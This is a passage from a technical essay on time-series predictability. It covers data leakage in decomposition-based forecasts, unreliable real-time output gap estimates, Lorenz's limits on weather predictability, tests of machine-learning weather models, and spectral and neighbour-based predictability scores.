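Splitting the series can also make it look predictable when it isn't. The tosses up to today explain 25% of the variance of tomorrow's slow part and 25% of the variance of its fast part. But the two parts add up to the toss, and the best forecast for a fair coin is zero, so the two forecasts always cancel. Forecasting the components well is therefore not evidence that the series itself can be forecast.

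### Approximate filters

A forecaster could use a causal filter that splits the series approximately, but some of the fast waves would then remain in the slow part, in the frequency gap that should be empty. Dokuchaev's predictors are not robust to this contamination. Suppose a predictor has an error of at most ε on a series with a perfectly empty gap. If the gap contains a little energy, the upper bound on the extra error grows at least as fast as a power of 1/ε as ε shrinks. A predictor that is more accurate on clean data can therefore amplify the contamination more.

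A second paper qualifies this result. Dokuchaev (2011), in *Predictors for discrete time processes with energy decay on higher frequencies*, studies series whose energy falls steeply towards the highest frequency without necessarily reaching zero before it. If noise of total strength ν contaminates the series, the error is at most

ε + ν(κ + 1)

where κ is the most by which the predictor amplifies any frequency. For a fixed ε, a small amount of noise does only limited harm. But κ grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Dokuchaev concludes that noise leaves a forecaster able to predict a range for the next value, though not the exact value.

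The amplification can be enormous even for a modest forecast. The paper's one-step predictor multiplies a wave of frequency λ, as it appears in the forecast error, by

| exp( −γ / (e^(iλ) + α) ) |

With γ = 2 and α = 0.875, one of the combinations the paper allows, this factor is between 0.34 and 0.37 for every wave in the lower half of the frequency range, but about 8.9 million for the fastest wave. A wave at that highest frequency with an amplitude of one millionth would add an error of about 9. This is an extreme case of the rule that a forecasting filter can weaken some frequencies only by strengthening others.

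For a series spread evenly over the slower half of the frequencies, this predictor leaves 12% to 14% of the variance unexplained, while the best formula with four past values leaves 8%. The advantage of Dokuchaev's predictor is that the forecaster doesn't need to know the shape of the spectrum. However, Dokuchaev says that standard statistical models such as autoregressions don't satisfy its assumptions, and that it is uncertain where to find real data that do.

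### Trends that change with hindsight

Separating a slow trend from faster fluctuations causes a similar problem at the end of the record. For example, a centred twelve-month average removes a yearly cycle by combining the six months before a date with the six months after it, so an analyst can't calculate July's value until the following January. An analyst who needs a figure in July has to estimate the next six months and revise the result later.

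Economists do this when they estimate the *output gap*, the percentage by which a country's output is above or below its trend. Central banks want to know the current gap because a large positive one suggests that the economy is overheating. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight ways of estimating the gap for the United States. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, they applied each method to the data economists had at the time. They compared the results with estimates for the same quarters based on data published in 2000.

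The table shows the four methods that need the least explanation. Three fit a simple line or curve to the whole record. The fourth, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, fits a trend that stays close to the data while bending as little as possible. The explained share, calculated from the paper's figures, measures how well the real-time estimate forecasts the final one, compared with always forecasting the average final gap.

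| Trend | Correlation with final estimate | Explained share | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.89 | −75% | 49% |
| Line with a bend in 1973 | 0.82 | 52% | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 0.58 | −14% | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 0.49 | −23% | 41% |

The explained share is negative for six of the eight methods, which means that always guessing the average final gap would have given a smaller mean squared error than using the real-time estimates. That average was known only in hindsight, but for the Hodrick–Prescott filter it was 0.04%, so a guess of zero would have done just as well.

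The real-time estimates from the straight-line trend rose and fell with the final ones but were 4.8 percentage points too low on average, which shows that correlation can be a misleading measure of accuracy. US growth slowed during the period, so adding later data lowered the trend and raised earlier output relative to it. In the 1975 recession, output was far below trend in the real-time estimate but roughly at trend in the final one.

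Most of the error came from not knowing the future. Statistical agencies' corrections to past output figures mattered less. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the typical revision was 1.83 percentage points, larger than the 1.65-point standard deviation of the final gap. The typical revision would still have been 1.60 points if agencies had never changed their first published figures.

The revisions were also persistent, so an estimate that was too low in one quarter was usually too low in the next. All eight methods underestimated the gap around the peaks of booms, when a central bank would most want to know it. Adding information about inflation did not make the estimates more reliable. These methods were mechanical, but the Federal Reserve staff's expert estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s were also heavily revised, typically by 2.84 points.

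A component that seems useful in hindsight can therefore fail in practice. In a later paper, *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many final estimates of the output gap appeared quite useful for predicting inflation, but real-time estimates of the same gaps did not perform nearly as well.

### Studies that let the future leak in

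Many researchers split a series into components and give these to a neural network or another forecasting model. Some split it with *wavelets*, short waves that each cover a limited stretch of time. Others use *empirical mode decomposition*, which follows the peaks and troughs of the series to separate fast oscillations from slower ones. They test the model by comparing its forecasts with the last part of the record.

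The test is invalid if they decompose the whole record first and set the test period aside afterwards. The component values just before each test date are then calculated partly from the values that the model has to forecast. Statisticians call this *leakage*. In the coin example, someone who knows all the tosses up to today can subtract their contribution from today's slow part. The remainder explains 81% of the variance of the next toss. A model that learned to do this subtraction would seem to forecast a fair coin very well.

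Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, tested three decomposition methods with the same kind of neural network on six series, including wave height, wind speed and temperature. When they decomposed the whole record, including the values to be forecast, errors fell sharply, by 91.4% for wave height with one method. When they recalculated the components for each forecast from past values alone, the network did slightly worse than without decomposition. In their test of empirical mode decomposition, most of the false improvement came from the fastest components.

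The experiment is better evidence that leakage causes the large gains than that components are useless. Jiang and colleagues describe decomposing the whole training period at once, so the training components still contained information from later values. The network could have learned to rely on clues that were missing in the test, which might explain why it did slightly worse.

Hydrologists had already found the same problem in forecasts of river flow. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested six models that combined a decomposition with a standard forecasting method. The six models did better than the standard methods alone when their components included later data, but worse in a true forecast of monthly flow.

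In *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*, Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020) show that adding one month of data can greatly change the components. They decomposed 791 months of flow in China's Wei River, up to November 2018, and then repeated the calculation with December added. The components hardly changed in the middle of the record, but they were completely different near its end, where the values matter most to a forecaster.

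Researchers have to repeat the decomposition for every forecast, using only the data available at that date. Decomposing the training and test periods separately isn't enough, because a component's value in the first test month would still depend on data from later test months.

Quilty and Adamowski (2018), in *Addressing the incorrect usage of wavelet-based hydrological and water resources forecasting models*, argued that leakage had produced many models that nobody could use for real forecasts. They proposed a type of wavelet calculation whose results don't change when new data arrive. The method discards values near the start of the record, where the filter doesn't have enough past data. With one of the longer wavelets, for example, Zuo and colleagues would have had to discard 286 of their 792 months.

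### A drought forecast without leakage

*Snow Changes Drought Characterization but Not Drought Predictability* (Forthman, Gluck and Kurnaz, 2026) shows why even a real improvement needs careful interpretation. The study forecast drought one month ahead at three weather stations in Ohio, with data from 1953 to 2026. The researchers recalculated the wavelet components for every forecast using only past data, and trained each neural network 100 times because the results depend partly on random starting values.

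Wavelet components reduced the error by 6% to 10% for drought indices based on three months of precipitation or of rain and snowmelt, but didn't help for six-month indices. However, the network without wavelets received only the two latest values of the index, while the wavelet components summarised a longer past. A linear formula with 7 to 12 past values was at least as accurate as the network with wavelets. When Forthman and colleagues gave the networks six past values, adding wavelets improved them by at most 4.5%, which made them only as accurate as the linear formula.

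The likely reason is the overlap between successive values of the index, the same effect that made Slutsky's sums of lottery digits predictable. This month's index and next month's share two of their three months of rain. If monthly rainfall were independent, with the same variance every month, the best linear formula with two past values would explain 47% of the variance of the next three-month total. With seven past values it would explain 59%, and its typical error would be about 13% smaller. The older values help, without any separation into frequencies, because they let the forecaster work out how much rain fell in each month.

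Forthman and colleagues scaled the drought indices using the whole record, including the test years, so a little information about the test years still leaked into the training data. This affects every model's data in the same way, so it probably doesn't change the comparison between models much.

### When components affect one another

Forecasting each band from its own past has another weakness. The waves in a stationary series are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on one another. In the atmosphere, the wind carries smaller whirls along and stretches them, so the equations of motion multiply components together. The product of two waves contains two new frequencies:

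2 cos(a) cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

For example, multiplying waves with periods of 5 and 6 hours produces waves with periods of 30 and 2.7 hours. An error in two fast waves can therefore become an error in a slow one.

*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) treats the atmosphere as a set of motions of different sizes, each with its own error, and calculates how the errors spread from one size to another. An error in the smallest motions soon makes them unpredictable and then spreads to larger ones. With the values Lorenz chose, forecasters could predict motions the size of a cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

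A simplified calculation shows why better measurements can't extend these limits indefinitely. Suppose an error takes a time T to spread from motions of one size to motions twice as large. Small whirls turn faster than large ones, so errors spread between them more quickly. In a standard model of turbulence, halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The total time for an infinitely small error to reach the largest motions is then

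T (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7 T

Suppose the last step, from 5,000 km to 10,000 km, takes five days. The table shows how long an error takes to reach 10,000 km from various starting sizes.

| Size of the motions where the error starts | Days to reach 10,000 km |
|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 5.0 |
| 1,250 km | 10.1 |
| About 300 km | 12.2 |
| About 10 km | 13.4 |
| Infinitely small | 13.5 |

Measuring everything down to 10 km instead of 300 km would extend the forecast by little more than a day. Perfectly measuring everything smaller than 10 km as well would add only about three more hours. In the logistic map, by contrast, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by about one step, however small the error already is.

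Lorenz's limit depends on how energetic the small motions are. If energy falls steeply enough as motions get smaller, errors take as long to spread between small motions as between large ones. Each halving of the size at which errors start then adds another five days to the forecast, so the forecast has no fixed limit.

### Testing the two-week limit with machine learning

Meteorologists often put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they adjusted the atmospheric state the model started from to make its forecast match the weather that followed. This reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average,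 and the forecasts had skill beyond 30 days.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. The result still suggests that a sufficiently accurate starting state would allow much longer forecasts. But the adjustments could also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same starting states to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather. The largest reduction in Pangu-Weather's error was 21%, about four days into the forecast. Some of the adjustments seem to have corrected real errors in the starting state, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

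Another objection is that such models may leave out the process that sets the limit. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig made very small changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state. In models based on physics, the resulting differences grow rapidly at first, but in Pangu-Weather they didn't. Someone relying on Pangu-Weather would therefore wrongly conclude that the atmosphere has no limit of predictability. With initial errors as large as those in current forecasts, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like the physical models. If GraphCast has the same fault, its long forecasts are weak evidence against Lorenz's limit, which depends on the rapid growth of very small errors.

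### When forecasting by component helps

A causal filter only summarises past values, so it can't add information. With unlimited data and the right model, splitting the series into frequency bands would make no difference. In practice, splitting can make a good forecast easier to find, especially if we can identify one of the components from something other than the recent record.

In the running example, the forecaster uses the calendar to separate the regular temperature cycle from the remaining variation. Adding the calendar to a one-month forecast based on the latest temperature cuts the mean squared error from about 16 to 3. A formula without the calendar would need many more past values to come close. The split works in real time because the forecaster knows the cycle in advance and doesn't need future temperatures to calculate it.

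The evidence is more mixed when the components come from the series itself. Zuo and colleagues recalculated the components each month and reported better river forecasts than with several methods that used no decomposition. They also trained their model on some of these end-of-record components, which have the kind of distortion found in real forecasts. Jin and Blanco-Encomienda (2025), in *Seasonal decomposition-enhanced deep learning architecture for probabilistic forecasting*, added a step to four neural networks that separates trend and seasonal parts in real time. Accuracy improved significantly on four artificial data sets and on oil prices. But Bašta (2018), in *Time series forecasting with a prior wavelet-based denoising step*, tried many ways of removing noise with wavelets before forecasting yearly economic and other series, and generally advised against doing so.

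Some of the benefit of decomposition may come from how a model learns. Luo and Wang (2025) report in *DecompNet* that a network can get the accuracy gains of decomposition without decomposing its input when it forecasts. This would make sense if decomposition mainly helps the network find a pattern already in the data.

Separate forecasts are most clearly useful when the components have different causes and can be predicted over different lengths of time. For example, forecasters can calculate the tide a year ahead, but for the storm surge at that range they have only the climatological distribution for the season.

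## Scores that estimate predictability from the spectrum

Before fitting any models, a shop chain with a sales series for every product would like to know which series are worth forecasting. Several popular scores estimate this from the spectrum alone. They are based on the idea that a series is regular if most of its variance is at a few frequencies and noise if its variance is spread over all frequencies.

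### Spectral entropy

Dividing the variance at each of K frequencies by the total gives shares p₁ to p_K that add up to 1, like probabilities. Their entropy is the *spectral entropy*:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

It is largest, at ln K, when every frequency has the same share. Goerg (2012), in *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)*, proposed scoring a series by how far it falls short of that maximum:

score = 1 − H / ln K

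A pure sine wave has all its variance at one frequency, so its entropy is 0 and its score is 1. The variance of white noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so in theory it scores 0. If the variance is spread evenly over 10 of 100 frequencies, the entropy is ln 10, which is half the maximum of ln 100, so the score is 0.5. Among Goerg's examples, daily returns on the US stock market score lowest, yearly tree ring growth comes next, and monthly temperatures in Nottingham score highest.

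The score therefore treats a regular cycle as predictable. For ten years of the running example, the true spectrum gives a score of about 0.87, but the residual alone gives 0.07. Nearly all of the score comes from the regular cycle, as it does for the explained share measured against the overall average.

The scale is also hard to interpret. The residual scores 0.07 even though the latest temperature explains 25% of its variance one month ahead. A series whose variance is spread evenly over half of 100 frequencies scores 0.15, but a linear formula can explain 99.8% of its variance one step ahead if the other half contains only very faint noise. The error of the best linear forecast depends on the geometric mean of the spectrum, in which nearly empty frequencies matter as much as full ones, whereas the entropy weights each frequency by its variance, so nearly empty ones hardly affect it.

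A longer record changes the score even if the series behaves as before. A series whose power is spread evenly over a tenth of the frequency range scores 0.5 with 100 frequencies, 0.33 with 1,000 and 0.25 with 10,000. Goerg's theoretical definition avoids this problem by using a continuous spectrum, but its scores have no upper limit, and the same series would score 1.25.

White noise doesn't score 0 in practice either, because chance makes some of its waves larger than others. Without smoothing, its average score is about 0.09 with 100 frequencies and still 0.05 with 10,000. Wang, Klee and Roos (2025), in *Time Series Forecastability Measures*, suggest comparing a series with white noise of the same length.

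Goerg justifies the score by imagining a sine wave with a random frequency, using the spectrum as the probability distribution. The less certain the frequency is, the less certain the wave's future values are. But this holds only before the forecaster has seen any data. In any sine wave, the sum of two values two steps apart is a fixed multiple of the value between them. Three values are usually enough to find that multiple and calculate every later value. If all frequencies were equally likely, the spectrum would be flat and the score would be 0, even though a forecaster could predict the series exactly from its fourth value on.

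The forecaster's rule in this example is nonlinear because it divides one past value by another. Goerg acknowledges that white noise is unpredictable only when "using linear predictors", and that the spectrum captures all the dependence in a series only if the series is normally distributed.

### A flat spectrum with an exact rule

The logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x), fails the same test even though it contains no sine wave. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088. The rule gives each next value exactly, but the values are uncorrelated at every lag.

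Writing x as (1 − cos θ)/2 shows why. The rule then becomes

4x(1 − x) = 1 − cos²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2

so each step simply doubles the angle θ. Over a long record, the angles are spread evenly around the circle. The covariance between values k steps apart is a quarter of the average of cos θ × cos(2ᵏθ). That average is zero, because the two factors are waves with different whole numbers of cycles around the circle. *The Emergence of the Normal Distribution in Deterministic Chaotic Maps* (2024) reaches the same result with an integral and gives the variance as 1/8.

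The spectrum is therefore flat and the score is 0. The best linear forecast is always 0.5, which explains none of the variation. A graph of each value against the next is a symmetrical arch, in which 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, and the best straight line through it is horizontal.

Even with the exact rule, the series can't be predicted far ahead, because small errors double on average at each step, as the angle does. An initial error of one millionth grows about a millionfold in 20 steps (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), which makes the forecast useless. *Logistic Map*, which proposes the rule as a random number generator, reports that a gap of one trillionth grows to about 0.1 in about 40 steps. Doubling the number of correct decimal places in the starting value therefore roughly doubles how far ahead the forecast is usable.

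Accuracy falls suddenly. If a forecaster measures the starting angle with a normally distributed error of one millionth of a radian, the best forecast h steps ahead has an explained share of exp(−4ʰ × 10⁻¹²).

| Steps ahead | Explained share |
|---|---|
| 17 | 98% |
| 18 | 93% |
| 19 | 76% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 21 | 1% |

The spectral score is 0 throughout. It is about right for 21 steps ahead and completely wrong for 17.

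### Neighbours and order patterns

*Nearest-neighbour* methods look for past moments that resemble the present and check what followed them. If the latest value of the logistic map is 0.300, the record might contain an earlier 0.302, followed by 0.843, and an earlier 0.699, followed by 0.842. The forecaster can then predict about 0.84 without knowing the formula. This doesn't work for white noise made of independent values, because what followed similar moments in the past is unrelated to what comes next.

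This method needs a long record to forecast a chaotic series far ahead. With 1,000 past values, the closest earlier angle typically differs from the present one by about 0.0016 radians. That difference doubles at each step and becomes too large for a useful forecast after about nine steps. Doubling the length of the record adds only one more step. Close matches are also much rarer when many variables describe each moment.

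*Permutation entropy*, which Bandt and Pompe introduced in 2002, uses only the order of neighbouring values. Three different numbers can appear in six orders, all equally likely if the numbers are independent. The entropy of the six frequencies is then ln 6, the largest possible.

The logistic map never produces three falling values in a row. Only a value above 0.75 is followed by a lower one, and that lower value is always below 0.75, so the next must be higher. The other five orders have probabilities of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. This gives an entropy of 1.49, or 83% of the maximum, and the missing order is conspicuous even in a sample of 100 separate groups of three. *A combinatorial view of stochastic processes* (2022) finds that such forbidden patterns distinguish the map from white noise, although its long series otherwise look like noise.

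Measurement noise can hide the rule. Near 0.75 the map's values barely change from one step to the next, so a small error can create three falls in a row. *Causality and the Entropy-Complexity Plane* (2011) adds increasingly strong noise to the map and compares the missing patterns with those in pure noise. This is necessary because short random records also lack some patterns by chance. For example, six numbers can appear in 720 orders, so a record of 500 values can't contain them all.

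Permutation entropy also ignores how much the values differ. A temperature series that rises by 10 degrees has the same pattern as one that rises by a hundredth of a degree, though the user may care only about the size of the rise.

### Do high scores go with accurate forecasts?

In *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a version of Goerg's score can help people choose a forecasting model. They first trained four models to forecast 96 steps ahead on artificial signals and three kinds of real data. Higher scores went with smaller errors. The correlation between the score and the mean squared error was −0.72 for the artificial signals, −0.68 for electricity generation, −0.75 for road traffic and −0.38 for heart rates from wearable devices.

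They then compared published results for 51 models on 28 data sets. The rank correlation between score and error was −0.65, so the score is informative but leaves much of the variation in error unexplained. The paper's p-value of about 10⁻²¹ overstates the evidence. The same correlation across 28 independent data sets would give a p-value of about 0.0002, so the calculation probably counts each data set several times, once for each type of model.

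The main practical finding is that the advantage of *zero-shot* models depends on the score. These models learn from many other series and then forecast a new one without further training. On data sets with scores above 0.5, statistical models and neural networks trained for the task had errors up to 60% larger than those of the zero-shot models. Below 0.4, the zero-shot models had no clear advantage, so Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend simpler models there.

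That recommendation needs more testing. On one data set with a score of 0.66, the statistical models beat the zero-shot ones by almost 50%. In the first set of experiments, a simple linear model called DLinear improved relative to models adapted from language models as scores rose, except on the heart-rate data. Those adapted models differ from the zero-shot ones, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that using a large pretrained model when the score is high is too simple a rule.

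Wang, Klee and Roos also found that some data sets with high scores seemed chaotic. They estimated the *largest Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which the logarithm of a small error grows. This exponent is ln 2 per step for the logistic map. A series can have both a strong cycle, which raises its spectral score, and chaotic departures from that cycle. They recommend using the exponent alongside the spectral score, but concede that neither measure can directly distinguish chaos from randomness.

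In their own test on retail sales, daily sales scored 0.37 for the total and 0.25 on average for single products. Forecast errors were smaller where scores were higher, with correlations of about 0.9 in magnitude. Much of this pattern probably arises because adding up many products averages out their noise, so it is weaker evidence that the score shows which of two products is easier to forecast.

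*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports a strong correlation between spectral entropy and forecasting performance across 54 energy data sets.

### Comparing the past with the actual future

*Beyond Model Ranking* (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) scores each forecast separately, because a single score for a whole series can't show that some weeks are harder to forecast than others. It estimates the *coherence* between the model's input and the stretch of data to be forecast at each frequency. Coherence is the share of the variance at that frequency in one stretch that a linear filter of the other could explain. The reference error is the sum of the unexplained variance over all frequencies, plus the squared difference between the two stretches' averages.

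In tests of five models on eight common data sets, this reference typically correlated with the models' actual errors at 0.8 or more. The predictable share also changed over time within one series, which Feng and colleagues call "predictability drift", and errors rose when it fell. An average over the whole test period can therefore make a model look bad just because the period was hard to predict.

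But the reference error is calculated from the actual future, so it can only explain errors afterwards. The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, since a future stretch with large swings tends to increase both the reference error and the model's squared error. This may be why permutation entropy, which doesn't depend on the size of the swings, did so badly in the same paper, where its correlation with DLinear's errors on electricity data was between 0.01 and 0.12.

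The reference is not a strict limit either, although the paper describes it as a lower bound for linear forecasts. On road traffic 96 steps ahead, the reference was 0.803, but DLinear, a linear model, had an error of 0.649. Feng and colleagues call their bound a conservative substitute for the true one. Their bound comes from one pair of short stretches, whereas DLinear can learn from the whole training record.

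These scores can underestimate predictability when the target depends nonlinearly on the input, unless the analyst knows which nonlinear terms to add. In one experiment, the input was a cosine wave x, and the target was the sum of x, a term based on x², a term based on x⁴ and a little noise. The estimated share of the target explained by the inputs was 0.13 with x alone, 0.66 with the x² term added, and 0.99 with both terms added. The target was almost fully predictable from x in all three cases.

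### A neighbour-based score

Shu and Lampos avoid this problem by using nearest neighbours. For each stretch of past data, their score, MAPS, finds the most similar stretches, about 12 in a record with several thousand. It then treats the future of each similar stretch as a vector and measures how closely these vectors point in the same direction. The score is the average agreement, from 0 to 1. MAPS can include other variables and has a separate value for each horizon.

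The test of MAPS used six artificial series of 4,000 values each, including a noisy chaotic system and a process that switches at random between two states. The true predictability could be calculated because the process that generated each series was known. The average correlation between MAPS and the true value across horizons was 0.963. The two spectral scores in the test did poorly on series without strong seasonality. They also couldn't show how predictability declines as the horizon grows, because each gives only one value per series.

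Shu and Lampos also fitted *ridge regression*, a linear forecast that keeps its weights small. It is much simpler than MAPS but came close to it, as its accuracy had a correlation of 0.924 with the true predictability. Even persistence reached 0.852. Fitting a quick forecast and checking its errors may therefore be almost as informative as computing a special score, at least when the series doesn't follow a strongly nonlinear rule.

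The spectral scores did far better on real weather, where the task was to forecast temperatures about 1.5 km up at 20 places around the world. Shu and Lampos calculated each score from earlier data and compared it with the accuracy a neural network later achieved. The table gives the correlation between score and accuracy across the 20 places when the network used 14 days of past data and 45 weather variables.

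| Score | Next day | Next 3 days | Next 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Goerg's score, temperature only | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second spectral score, average of all variables | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Second spectral score, temperature only | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

MAPS and Goerg's score perform almost equally well. The second spectral score, the version that Wang, Yang and colleagues used, looks much worse when averaged over all 45 variables. But it performs about as well as the other two when applied to temperature alone, so the averaging caused most of the difference.

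The seasons may explain why the spectral scores rank the places so well. The network's accuracy was measured by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is high wherever summer and winter differ greatly. A strong yearly cycle also concentrates the spectrum. Testing whether the scores predict skill beyond the seasons would require repeating the test with departures from each date's average.

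MAPS has a clearer advantage when the place stays the same and the forecast horizon or the length of the past data changes. In this test, its correlation with the network's accuracy was 0.96 for weather and 0.83 for flu, while the spectral scores didn't change. Adding data from neighbouring places improved the forecasts and raised MAPS, but Goerg's score of the temperature stayed the same because it doesn't use other variables.

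MAPS measures the direction of the futures but not their size. A nearly constant series with rare spikes scored 0.97, which would mislead someone who needs to predict the spikes.

Scores based on the same idea can also differ widely. For a smooth exponential curve, Goerg's score was 0.45 and the second spectral score was 0.92, so a threshold such as 0.5 means little unless everyone calculates the score the same way.

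### Screening large numbers of series

One objection to spectral scores is that a single number doesn't show how predictability varies with the forecast horizon. The logistic map is an extreme case, but a seasonal series can also be hard to predict six months ahead and easy to predict twelve months ahead. Another objection is that a score computed from one series ignores everything else the forecaster might know. Hospital admissions may look random in their own record but be predictable from a flu outbreak that doctors have already reported.

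Spectral scores also assume that the future will resemble the past, which can fail. Shu and Lampos trained a model on the weather in one place and tested it in others. Scores calculated from the training data were almost uncorrelated with the model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.09 for MAPS and between −0.11 and 0.11 for the other five scores. When they included the test data in the calculation, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.68, but a forecaster would not have had that data in time.

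Wang, Yang and colleagues accept most of these limits. They recommend at least 1,000 measurements and advise caution when the series has changed its behaviour or depends on outside shocks. They propose the score as a "first-pass filter" before proper testing, because it takes seconds to calculate, while training and comparing many models can take days.

Screening can also work in practice with scores that don't come from the spectrum. In *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026) studied 2,807 weekly series from the German electricity grid, such as voltage distortion. They fitted eight forecasting models to two years of data and tested them on the next 36 weeks. Two quick measures of the training data were strongly related to the accuracy of all eight models. One was the *crest factor*, the highest value divided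 by the typical size. The other was *SVD entropy*, which reflects how many basic shapes are needed to rebuild short stretches of the series. Feistel and colleagues used both to estimate the chance of a poor forecast, so that engineers could review the doubtful series themselves.

Forecasting by repeating last year's values takes no longer than calculating a spectrum, and the forecast's errors are in the user's own units and at the horizon that matters. In the German study, the best model's average percentage error was only 6% smaller than that of this seasonal naive forecast, though the model was more accurate on 72% of the series. A spectral score is more useful when the record is too short to set aside a test period, but that is also when the spectrum is hardest to estimate.

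The score is safer for deciding which series to test first than for deciding which ones to discard. Testing an unpredictable series because it scored high wastes some computing time. But a low score can lead someone to discard a series that follows a nonlinear rule, or one that another variable predicts well, and nobody may ever discover the mistake.
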